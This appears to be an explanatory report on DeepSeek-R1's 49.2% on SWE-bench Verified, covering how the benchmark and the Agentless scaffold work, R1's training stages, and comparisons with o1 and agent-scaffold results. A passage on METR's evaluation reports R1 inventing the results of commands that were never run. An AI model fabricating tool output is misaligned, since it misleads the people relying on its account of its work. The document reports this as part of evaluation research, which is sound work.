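# DeepSeek-R1's 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified (January 2025)

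## What did DeepSeek report, and what does SWE-bench Verified test?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accompanying technical report, gives the model a score of 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from real open-source projects. The report also lists 48.9% for o1-1217, the 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sells access to o1 but keeps the model itself on its own servers. The gap of 0.3 percentage points amounts to one or two tasks, so the two scores are effectively a tie.

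### The model and the reports about it

DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and its research team is in Hangzhou. When it released R1, DeepSeek (2025) described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and put the code and the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own machines.

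DeepSeek's announcement called R1 "fully open-source", which overstates its openness. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of how open AI models are, lists the pretraining data as undocumented apart from a claimed total of 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinese and English. An outsider can run R1 and repeat the test, but can't rebuild the model or search its training text for the test's answers.

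R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the computation per token to that of a much smaller model, though the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on R1's output. It published their scores in mathematics, science and competitive programming but not on SWE-bench Verified, so the 49.2% applies only to the full-size model.

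R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* credits OpenAI's o1 series with being the first to raise accuracy by lengthening that chain. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base version of a general-purpose model it released in December 2024. It trained R1 to reason largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

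The research report exists in three versions. The original preprint, from January 2025, contains a table comparing R1 with o1. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its main text reports R1's scores at successive stages of training, and its supplement compares R1 with other companies' models. DeepSeek also issued an expanded version of the preprint, with long appendices on the composition of the training data, the cost of training, the prompts, and the filtering meant to keep test questions out of the training text.

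Some scores changed between versions of the paper. DeepSeek had trained a related model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, without first showing it worked examples. The January version gives R1-Zero a score of 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and the *Nature* version gives 77.9%. R1's score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 49.2%.

### How a repaired bug becomes a test

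Programmers keep much of the world's open-source code on GitHub. A user who finds a fault opens an "issue" describing it, and a programmer who has a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that usually comes with new tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. The original SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, turns these pairs of issues and fixes into tasks. According to Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks, it has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. The repositories include the web framework Django, the algebra package SymPy and the astronomy library Astropy.

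OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch (a change to one or more files). It doesn't have access to the gold patch, which is the human-written fix that the project merged, or to the tests that will grade its work.

Those hidden tests fall into two groups. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the fault is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the new change has broken anything else. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A model's resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves, and 49.2% corresponds to 246 tasks out of 500.

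An advantage of grading by tests is that nobody needs to judge whether a patch looks right. A model can get credit for a solution the original programmer never thought of. But the programmer wrote the tests for one particular fix, and they can require things that aren't in the issue.

In an example OpenAI gives from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test requires the repaired function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. A model that sees only the issue has practically no chance of guessing that wording.

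OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified with the benchmark's original developers to remove tasks like this one. It recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Each candidate first had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then independently reviewed each problem, rating from 0 to 3 how badly the issue text underspecified the task and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major defect.

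Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Some problems had both flaws and some had other defects. In total, the review removed 68.3% of the problems, leaving roughly 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, including as many as it could of the problems that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

Scores were much higher after the cleaning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench at best and 33.2% of the Verified set. An easier mix of problems could explain part of the rise, but OpenAI also found higher scores among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't be compared directly with a score on the original SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*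 (OpenAI, 2026) reported flawed tests that OpenAI's reviewers had missed.

Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has broken those estimates down:

| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of the 500 tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
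| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considers the estimates too optimistic, but the estimates do correlate with the amount of code changed in the human fix. Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark measures whether a model can make simple edits to an existing codebase, which is a useful skill but much narrower than "software engineering", the label usually attached to the score.

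### One task from start to finish

The task with the identifier django__django-11099 shows what this means in practice. Django checks new usernames against a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes which strings to accept. Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported to Django's developers that the check had a hole. The pattern was:

```
^[\w.@+-]+$
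```

The caret marks the start of the string. The square brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), and the plus sign after them means "one or more". The dollar sign is supposed to mark the end, but in Python it also matches just before a line break at the end of a string. The name "alice" followed by a line break is therefore accepted, even though the line break is not a permitted character.

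The model receives this report and a copy of Django from before the repair. The report is unusually generous. Besides describing the fault, Grosse named the module that contained it and suggested a new pattern, with `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end. `\Z` matches only at the true end of the string. The gold patch changes one line in each of two classes, one that checks names in plain ASCII characters and one that handles Unicode:

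```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The minus sign marks the removed line and the plus sign marks its replacement. Grosse had suggested `\A`, but the contributor who wrote the human fix kept the caret after confirming that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting. A model that copied Grosse's suggestion word for word would produce a different patch from the gold one, but the repaired software would accept and reject the same names, so both patches would get the same result on any test of its behaviour.

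Suppose a test gives the validator "alice" followed by a line break and expects an error. The old code raises no error, so the test fails. With `\Z` in place, the validator raises the error and the test passes, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. A test that submits plain "alice" and expects it to be accepted passes both before and after the fix, so it guards against a repair that rejects valid usernames. A model that fixed only the ASCII class would leave the bug in the Unicode class. If the hidden tests covered both classes, that model would score zero for the task, the same as a model that had done nothing.

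The ticket is marked "easy pickings" in Django's tracker, and its fix changes only two lines, which puts it at the simple end of the benchmark. The fix has also been public for years in the source code of Django 4.2, which contains `\Z` in both classes, so any model trained on code from the web may have been trained on it. The presence of test problems or their solutions in training data is called contamination. In 2026, OpenAI got a Google model to reproduce this patch by giving it little more than the task's identifier.

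### Why a score belongs to more than the model

A language model on its own only produces text. It can't open a file, and a large repository won't fit into a single prompt. Other software, called the scaffold, has to give it code, turn its answer into an edit, run any necessary commands and choose what to submit.

For the Django task, a scaffold with fixed steps might prompt the model to pick out relevant files, then show it the file with the two validators and prompt it for a fix. An agent scaffold would let the model choose its own steps. The model could search the repository and write a short script to confirm that the validators accept the line break before editing the file.

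The choice of scaffold can change a model's score about tenfold. OpenAI compared published results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark. GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that retrieved code and pasted it into the prompt, and 28.3% with a more elaborate one called CodeR.

The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so a high place there may reflect the scaffold as much as the model. To compare models directly, the benchmark's maintainers also run each one in the same minimal agent, which provides only a command line. They warn that even these results are not necessarily comparable between the agent's first and second major versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks the group's own runs of the test, reports that scores rose significantly when the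 group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

A resolved rate therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. DeepSeek obtained its 49.2% by running R1 in Agentless, a fixed-step scaffold. It took o1's 48.9% from OpenAI's official reports and did not run o1 itself.

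## How was the 49.2% produced?

Agentless determined which code R1 received, how many patches it generated and which patch was submitted as its answer. R1's training had focused on mathematics, science and programming contests and included little practice at fixing code in real repositories.

### From a bug report to a submitted patch

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, asked whether automatic software repair needs an agent. They argued that agents misuse their tools, can take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and tend to build on their early mistakes. In Agentless, the model does a series of narrow tasks, and ordinary software passes the results from one task to the next. The numbers below are the paper's default settings with GPT-4o.

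Agentless first finds the code to change. It gives the model the issue and a tree of the repository's folder and file names, and the model lists the files most likely to need editing. Agentless also runs a separate search using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text so that similar passages get similar numbers. For this search, the model rules out irrelevant folders, and Agentless splits the remaining code into chunks. An embedding model converts the issue and each chunk into embeddings, and Agentless picks the files whose chunks have embeddings most similar to the issue's. It then combines the two lists and keeps three files.

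Those files are long, so Agentless reduces each one to a skeleton containing little more than the headers of its classes and functions. The model picks the parts worth reading from the skeletons. It then receives their full code and identifies the exact places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times to produce four sets of edit locations.

Narrowing the code this way shortens the prompt but leaves out some of the code that needs editing. On SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset, the chosen files contained all the locations edited in the gold patch for 81.7% of tasks. The selected classes and functions contained them for 58.3%, and each of the four final sets did for about 49%. These figures aren't strict upper limits on the share of tasks solved, because a patch can sometimes fix a bug from a different place.

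For each set of locations, the model is given the code with ten extra lines on either side and generates ten patches, 40 in all. Each patch contains the lines to replace and the new ones, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole file.

Agentless must then choose one patch without access to the hidden tests that will grade it. The model writes 40 candidate reproduction tests, small programs meant to print "Issue reproduced" on the faulty code and "Issue resolved" on repaired code. Agentless runs them on the original repository, discards those that fail to show the fault, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the repository's existing tests and notes which pass. The model removes any of these that a correct fix might break, and the remaining tests serve as regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't damaged anything else.

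The selection goes as follows:

1. Agentless runs the regression tests on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
2. It runs the reproduction test on those and keeps the ones that print "Issue resolved". If none does, it falls back on the regression results.
3. It strips out differences in spacing and comments, counts identical patches, and submits the most frequent one.

Testing the patches improved the selection. On SWE-bench Lite, Xia and colleagues resolved 77 of the 300 tasks by counting votes alone, 81 after adding the regression tests and 96 after adding the reproduction test. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 tasks, so Agentless failed to select a correct patch for 30 of them. The reproduction tests were also unreliable. Agentless found a test that showed the fault for 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests printed "Issue resolved" when the researchers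 applied the gold patch.

### The Django task as an illustration

The username bug in django__django-11099 shows how these steps fit together. The counts here are invented because DeepSeek has not described R1's run on this task.

Grosse's report names the faulty module, so the model should easily pick the right file from the tree. The skeleton shows two validator classes, and the edit locations are the two lines that hold the patterns. Suppose 20 of the 40 patches replace `$` with `\Z` in both classes, another 12 also change `^` to `\A`, as Grosse suggested, and the last 8 repair only the ASCII class.

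The reproduction test gives the ASCII validator "alice" followed by a line break. The old code accepts the name, so the test prints "Issue reproduced". All 40 patches make it print "Issue resolved", including the 8 that leave the Unicode class broken. If none of the existing tests use a name ending in a line break, all 40 patches pass those too.

In the vote, Agentless submits the version with 20 votes, which is correct. The clean-up before the count doesn't change characters inside a pattern, so the groups of 20 and 12 count as different patches even though they behave identically. If the correct patches had split 13 to 12 and the other 15 had fixed only the ASCII class, Agentless would have submitted a wrong patch even though 25 of its 40 candidates were right.

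### The settings DeepSeek reported and the ones it left out

"One attempt" at a task therefore means one run of the whole pipeline, ending in one submitted patch. With the default settings, the pipeline samples 40 patches and 40 tests to produce that submission.

The amount of sampling can change a score substantially. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tested a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on SWE-bench Verified with a simplified Agentless. The model scored 43.1% as pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and 53.8% when the researchers generated more candidates and used tests and voting to choose among them.

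*DeepSeek-R1* gives a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 output tokens for its benchmarks in general. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. By default, Agentless instead samples some outputs at a temperature of 0.8 and generates the rest with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding made reasoning models repeat themselves, so it probably changed these defaults, but it doesn't say so.

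Several details that someone would need to reproduce the 49.2% are missing:

- **The version of Agentless.** Xia and colleagues revised the scaffold during 2024, and other groups built tools on earlier versions.
- **The number of patches and tests sampled per task.** DeepSeek may have kept the default of 40 each or used far fewer.
- **The number of repeated runs.** DeepSeek generated 64 answers per question for AIME, 16 for Codeforces and 8 for LiveCodeBench (two tests of competitive programming), but gives no number for SWE-bench Verified.
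- **The cost.** Xia and colleagues spent an average of $0.70 and about 78,000 tokens per task with GPT-4o. R1 writes much longer answers. On competition mathematics problems from 2024 it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and 80 samples of that length would come to about 700,000 tokens per task.

DeepSeek also prints example prompts for most of its benchmarks, but none for this one.

DeepSeek lists GPT-4o at 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the same score that Xia and colleagues had published for that version of the model. DeepSeek may have copied their figure, or it may have run the default settings and got the same result. The scores for R1 and the four other models from its development probably each come from a single run. One pass through 500 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.2%, and all five scores are such multiples, whereas averages over several runs would often fall in between.

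### The score at each stage of training

DeepSeek published a score for each of those five models. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, provides a reference point.

| Model | Main training step | SWE-bench Verified | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary training as a chat model | 42.0% | 1134 |
| R1-Zero | RL directly on the base model | 43.2% | 1444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 39.6% | 1534 |
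| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks | 44.6% | 1687 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 45.6% | 1746 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 49.2% | 2029 |

The RL stages all used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer receives a reward. On a mathematics problem the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

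```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

With this process alone, R1-Zero resolved six more tasks than V3, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of clearer reasoning, training it to imitate them. The resulting model, Dev1, followed instructions better than R1-Zero but resolved 18 fewer tasks. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small dataset.

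The next round of RL produced Dev2 and added 5 points, the largest rise between consecutive stages. In this round, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, even though experiments with a smaller model had shown that this reward slightly lowered coding performance.

For Dev3, DeepSeek used the model from that round to generate several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, a technique called rejection sampling. This gave about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks, including some program repair and front-end web development. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

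The repair examples had little visible effect on SWE-bench Verified, where Dev3 resolved only five more tasks than Dev2. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. DeepSeek attributes the increase to the additional general and code-engineering data.

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. It combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which DeepSeek used only in the final 400 steps. Guo and colleagues call the resulting gains in code and mathematics "marginal", but this stage added 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, half of R1's lead over V3. They also mark the 49.2% as statistically significant at the 1% level, without saying which score they compared it with. If each score came from a single run, an ordinary two-sample test would not find a 3.6-point gap on 500 tasks significant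 at that level.

### Why R1 had little practice at software engineering

R1's training included tasks that resemble SWE-bench. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 8,000 bug-fixing problems taken from GitHub issues. As in SWE-bench, the repaired code has to pass a set of tests.

The report is inconsistent about the total number of coding prompts. Its text lists 17,000 programming-contest questions "along with" the 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which makes 25,000, but its summary table gives 17,000 for both kinds together. With either total, bug-fixing problems make up roughly a tenth of the reasoning prompts used for RL. DeepSeek doesn't say how many program-repair examples are in the fine-tuning data.

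DeepSeek says it made little use of large-scale RL for software engineering because checking the answers takes too long. Each GRPO step uses 32 questions with 16 answers each, so 512 answers need a reward before the model can learn from them. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs (the processors used to train AI models), or just over a minute per step on average. A program can easily check mathematics answers at that pace because it only has to compare them with the known results, but for a software task the system has to apply each patch to a copy of the repository and run its tests. It would have had to finish more than seven test runs per second to keep up.

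Other developers face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that checking mathematics by rule is orders of magnitude faster than checking code. They trained their model on one subject at a time, with software engineering last, partly so that slow code checks didn't delay the faster mathematics updates.

DeepSeek lists software engineering among R1's limitations, saying the model had not shown "a huge improvement" over V3 in that area. R1 scored 7.2 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of 36 tasks, and 3.7 points higher on Aider-Polyglot. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the rating rose from 1134 for V3, ahead of 59% of human competitors, to 2029 for R1, ahead of 96%.

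Contest problems suited R1's training much better than repository tasks did. Each one is self-contained, a program can grade the answer quickly, and DeepSeek had thousands of similar questions to train on. R1's lack of practice on repositories could plausibly explain the smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified, but the Agentless scaffold may also have contributed. If Agentless drops a relevant function during its search, longer reasoning about the patch can't make up for it. No published experiment separates the two effects for R1.

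DeepSeek said it would address the weakness in later versions by applying rejection sampling to software tasks or by running the tests in the background during RL. Wang and colleagues list R1-0528, the May 2025 update, at 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless.

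## Did R1 match o1, other closed models and coding agents?

R1 and o1 had nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek and OpenAI each tested only their own model, under different rules. When other groups ran R1 in agent scaffolds, it did far worse than the leading closed models and little or no better than DeepSeek's models without long reasoning.

### Where o1's 48.9% comes from

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek copied o1's score instead of testing the model because o1's API (the interface outside developers use) was hard to access from mainland China.

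OpenAI (2024) reported the 48.9% for a new version of o1 when it opened the model to API customers on 17 December 2024. The announcement also lists o1-preview, an earlier model in the series, at 41.3%. It doesn't specify the scaffold, the number of tasks or the number of attempts.

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the model's safety tests, came out twelve days before the 17 December version of o1 and gave much lower scores: 40.9% for o1 and 41.3% for o1-preview. New post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) may explain most of the 8-point rise in the 17 December version. R1 tied with that version but would have had a clear lead over the o1 of early December.

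According to the system card, o1 couldn't yet use tools to run code or edit files, so OpenAI ran it in Agentless. OpenAI gave it five tries at each task and averaged the results to get pass@1. It left empty patches out of the average unless all five were empty, in which case the task counted as a failure. If o1 wrote two correct patches, one wrong one and two empty ones, it would score 2 out of 3, or 67%, for that task. A plain average over all five tries would be 40%.

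OpenAI probably used the same method for the 48.9%. The announcement lists that score beside the system card's 41.3% for o1-preview, which would be odd if the two came from different methods. The 48.9% also seems to be an average, since it isn't a multiple of 0.2%.

The number of tasks behind o1's 48.9% is less certain. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from early 2025, lists o1 at 48% with version 1.0 of Agentless and five tries per task. That test covered only the 477 tasks OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. If the 48.9% also refers to 477 tasks, o1 resolved the equivalent of about 233. Its score on the full set could then be between 46.7%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 51.3%, if it resolved them all.

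Both companies seem to have used Agentless, but not necessarily in the same way. OpenAI's description, "5 tries to generate a candidate patch", may mean that OpenAI graded each candidate without the usual selection by tests and a vote. That would have put o1 at a disadvantage, since sampling and selection added more than 10 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI's treatment of empty patches could only have helped o1. Neither company published enough detail to show which effect was larger.

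### How large a gap 500 tasks can show

Even identical test conditions couldn't have separated two scores this close. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar repairs, the standard error of R1's score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

```
sqrt(0.492 × 0.508 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points
```

R1's score of 49.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 44.8% to 53.6%. R1 leads o1 by 0.3 points, but a lead would have to be about 6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

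A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive because it would count only the tasks that one model resolved and the other failed. If there were 100 such tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 10 tasks, and a lead of about 20 would be significant. R1's lead is one or two tasks. DeepSeek and OpenAI reported only totals, so outsiders can't make this comparison for the two official scores.

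There is therefore no detectable difference between R1 and o1 on this test in these data. They don't show that R1 was ahead or that the models were equally good, since a true difference of several points in either direction would fit the same scores.

### The other closed models

DeepSeek also compared R1 with three other closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the American company Anthropic, and o1-mini is a smaller and faster version of o1.

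| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 45.3% | 717 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 53.3% | 2029 |
| o1-1217 | 48.9% | 61.7% | 2061 |
| o1-mini | 41.6% | 32.9% | 1820 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.8% | 16.0% | 759 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved eight more tasks than R1, again too small a gap to mean much. R1's lead of 52 tasks over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance, and its lead of 38 over o1-mini is probably real too. R1 was therefore in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, along with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

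Claude has the highest score in the table for repairing software and the lowest Codeforces rating, and it doesn't use the long chain of thought of a reasoning model. R1's Codeforces rating is almost three times as high, but R1 did no better than Claude on repository tasks. Skill at contest problems was evidently a poor predictor of how well a model fixes bugs in existing code.

The Aider-Polyglot results give less support to the claim that R1 matched o1. DeepSeek had the models write their answers as edits to the existing code, and o1 led R1 by 8.4 points, which DeepSeek acknowledges. DeepSeek again copied the o1 figure, so small differences in the set-up could account for part of the gap.

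Claude's 50.8% is presumably an Agentless score like R1's, so the table doesn't show how well any of these models could fix software when choosing their own actions.

### R1 in agent scaffolds

OpenAI's results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, show how much an agent scaffold could raise a model's score. With Agentless, a fixed-step scaffold, o3-mini scored 39%, well behind o1's 48% and R1's 49.2%. OpenAI also ran a slightly earlier version of o3-mini in an internal scaffold with tools for editing files and debugging in repeated rounds. That version averaged 61% over four tries, about 12 points above R1's official score.

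R1's score fell instead. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the government, reported that R1 scored 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half its score with Agentless. The result appears in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which also covers several older models.

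The closed models in the same comparison scored much higher, with 63.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4. Both came out months after R1, so their lead doesn't show how R1 compared with its contemporaries. The comparison does show that R1 was much closer to Opus 4 in mathematics than in software repair. On OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 58.3% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%, a gap of about 8 points, while the gap on SWE-bench Verified was 41 points.

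CAISI isn't a neutral party. When NIST announced CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI's scaffold may also have lowered scores. For a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST describes a simple, general-purpose agent with a token limit. If CAISI tested R1 in a similar way, R1's long chains of thought would have reached the limit quickly.

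DeepSeek's own figures support this, however. CometAPI's *What is DeepSeek V3.1* reproduces a table in which DeepSeek gives R1-0528, the May 2025 update, 44.6% in "agent mode". CAISI got the same score, though the match may be a coincidence. With Agentless, R1-0528 scored 57.6%, according to Wang and colleagues, so the agent scaffold lowered its score by 13 points.

The table also includes the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, which, unlike R1, doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 45.4% in DeepSeek's agent scaffold, slightly above R1-0528. With Agentless, by contrast, the original R1 had beaten the original V3 by 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the V3 update scored 13.3% and R1-0528 scored 5.7%.

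The lowest scores come from Princeton University. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard uses 50 tasks drawn at random from the 500 and covers two scaffolds. SWE-Agent is designed for software repair, and HAL Generalist Agent for many kinds of work. R1 resolved three of the 50 tasks in one set-up and none in the other. Several stronger models also came close to zero in one of their two set-ups:

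| Model | Better set-up | Weaker set-up |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning effort) | 54% | 6% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 24% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 0% |

OpenAI's o3 resolved 23 tasks in one set-up and none in the other, so a score near zero can result from a poor fit between model and scaffold. R1's 0% is therefore weak evidence of what it could do. That run cost $4.16, or about 8 cents per task, which suggests that R1 stopped early on most tasks. R1's 6% is harder to dismiss because it was the better of its two results. The March version of V3 resolved 12 tasks in its better set-up, four times as many as R1. With only 50 tasks and one run of each, the exact figures are very uncertain.

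### What went wrong when R1 used tools

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the most detailed account of R1's behaviour as an agent. METR used its own set of 76 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and timed human experts on most of them. It then estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, for each model to have a 50% chance of success. The estimate was about 35 minutes for R1 and about 33 for V3. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview and far behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it had tied with on SWE-bench Verified.

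METR's tests also allow a rough comparison with o1. Six of the tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, where a better solution earns a higher score. METR gave R1 16 hours on each, divided into half-hour attempts, and kept the best result. R1 then did about as well as o1 did in one hour. METR adapted its scaffolds to each model, so the comparison wasn't controlled, but the difference in time is large.

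Agent scaffolds usually rely on function calling, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. R1 didn't support function calling when METR tested it, so METR instructed it to write its commands in marked code blocks and ran only the first block in each reply. R1 still sometimes wrote no command or several at once. It also made up the results of commands that the scaffold had never run.

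In the Django task, for example, an agent could begin with a short script that gives the validator "alice" followed by a line break. The model can't know the result until the scaffold runs the script. A model with R1's habit might write the script and then, in the same chain of thought, invent an error message from the validator. It would conclude that Django already rejects the name and needs no fix.

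METR also found that R1 was poor at recovering from its own mistakes. It tried several times to debug its code and failed, when starting again might have worked better. Its chains of thought were long and repetitive, and it couldn't shorten them when METR warned that its token budget was running out.

Agentless has none of these requirements, because ordinary software runs the tests and can discard a bad patch. In an agent scaffold, a bad edit or an invented test result stays in the history and affects every later step.

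R1's training explains much of this. In RL on mathematics and contest problems, the model didn't have to run a command, read the output and change its plan. The expanded version of DeepSeek's report adds that the fine-tuning data consisted mostly of exchanges with one prompt and one response. DeepSeek acknowledged the weakness: *DeepSeek-R1* lists function calling and conversations with several turns among the areas in which R1 was worse than V3.

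OpenAI's o3-mini had similar trouble in one test, which shows that the problem wasn't unique to DeepSeek. It scored 0% when OpenAI asked it to reproduce its own staff's code changes, because it kept trying to use a command-line tool that didn't exist in that set-up, despite repeated corrections. The same model family reached 61% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold built for editing and debugging.

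A better scaffold might therefore have helped R1 as well. METR noticeably improved its results with less than a week of adjustments and warned that further work could raise them again. But poor scaffolds can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek had good reason to build an agent framework that suited its own models, and R1-0528 still did no better in it than the March version of V3.

DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, makes training the more likely cause. Released in August 2025, it scored 66.0% in DeepSeek's agent mode, more than 20 points above R1-0528. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* reports that V3.1 had the same architecture as its predecessors. DeepSeek credited post-training for the model's better tool use and its improvement on multi-step tasks. METR had suggested post-training as a remedy for R1 five months earlier.

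## What did the result show about open-weight software engineering?

R1, which anyone could download, matched o1's published score on SWE-bench Verified about five weeks after OpenAI announced that score. But open-weight models had improved more in December 2024, with DeepSeek-V3.

### How much of the score V3 already had

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares V3 with earlier open-weight models in Agentless. Adding R1 gives this sequence:

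| Open-weight model | Parameters | SWE-bench Verified, Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (September 2024) | 236 billion | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 49.2% |

V3 beat Llama 3.1, the best of the older models, by 17.5 points, and R1 added another 7.2. About 70% of the gain from Llama 3.1 to R1 therefore came with V3. V3 had also beaten GPT-4o, which scored 38.8%, so R1 wasn't the first open-weight model to beat a well-known closed one on this test.

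V3's 42.0% is an imperfect baseline because some of it may come from the same reasoning research that produced R1. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on output from early models in the R1 series. In an experiment with V2.5, training on such output raised the score on LiveCodeBench's contest problems from 31.1% to 37.4%. DeepSeek published no such experiment for SWE-bench Verified.

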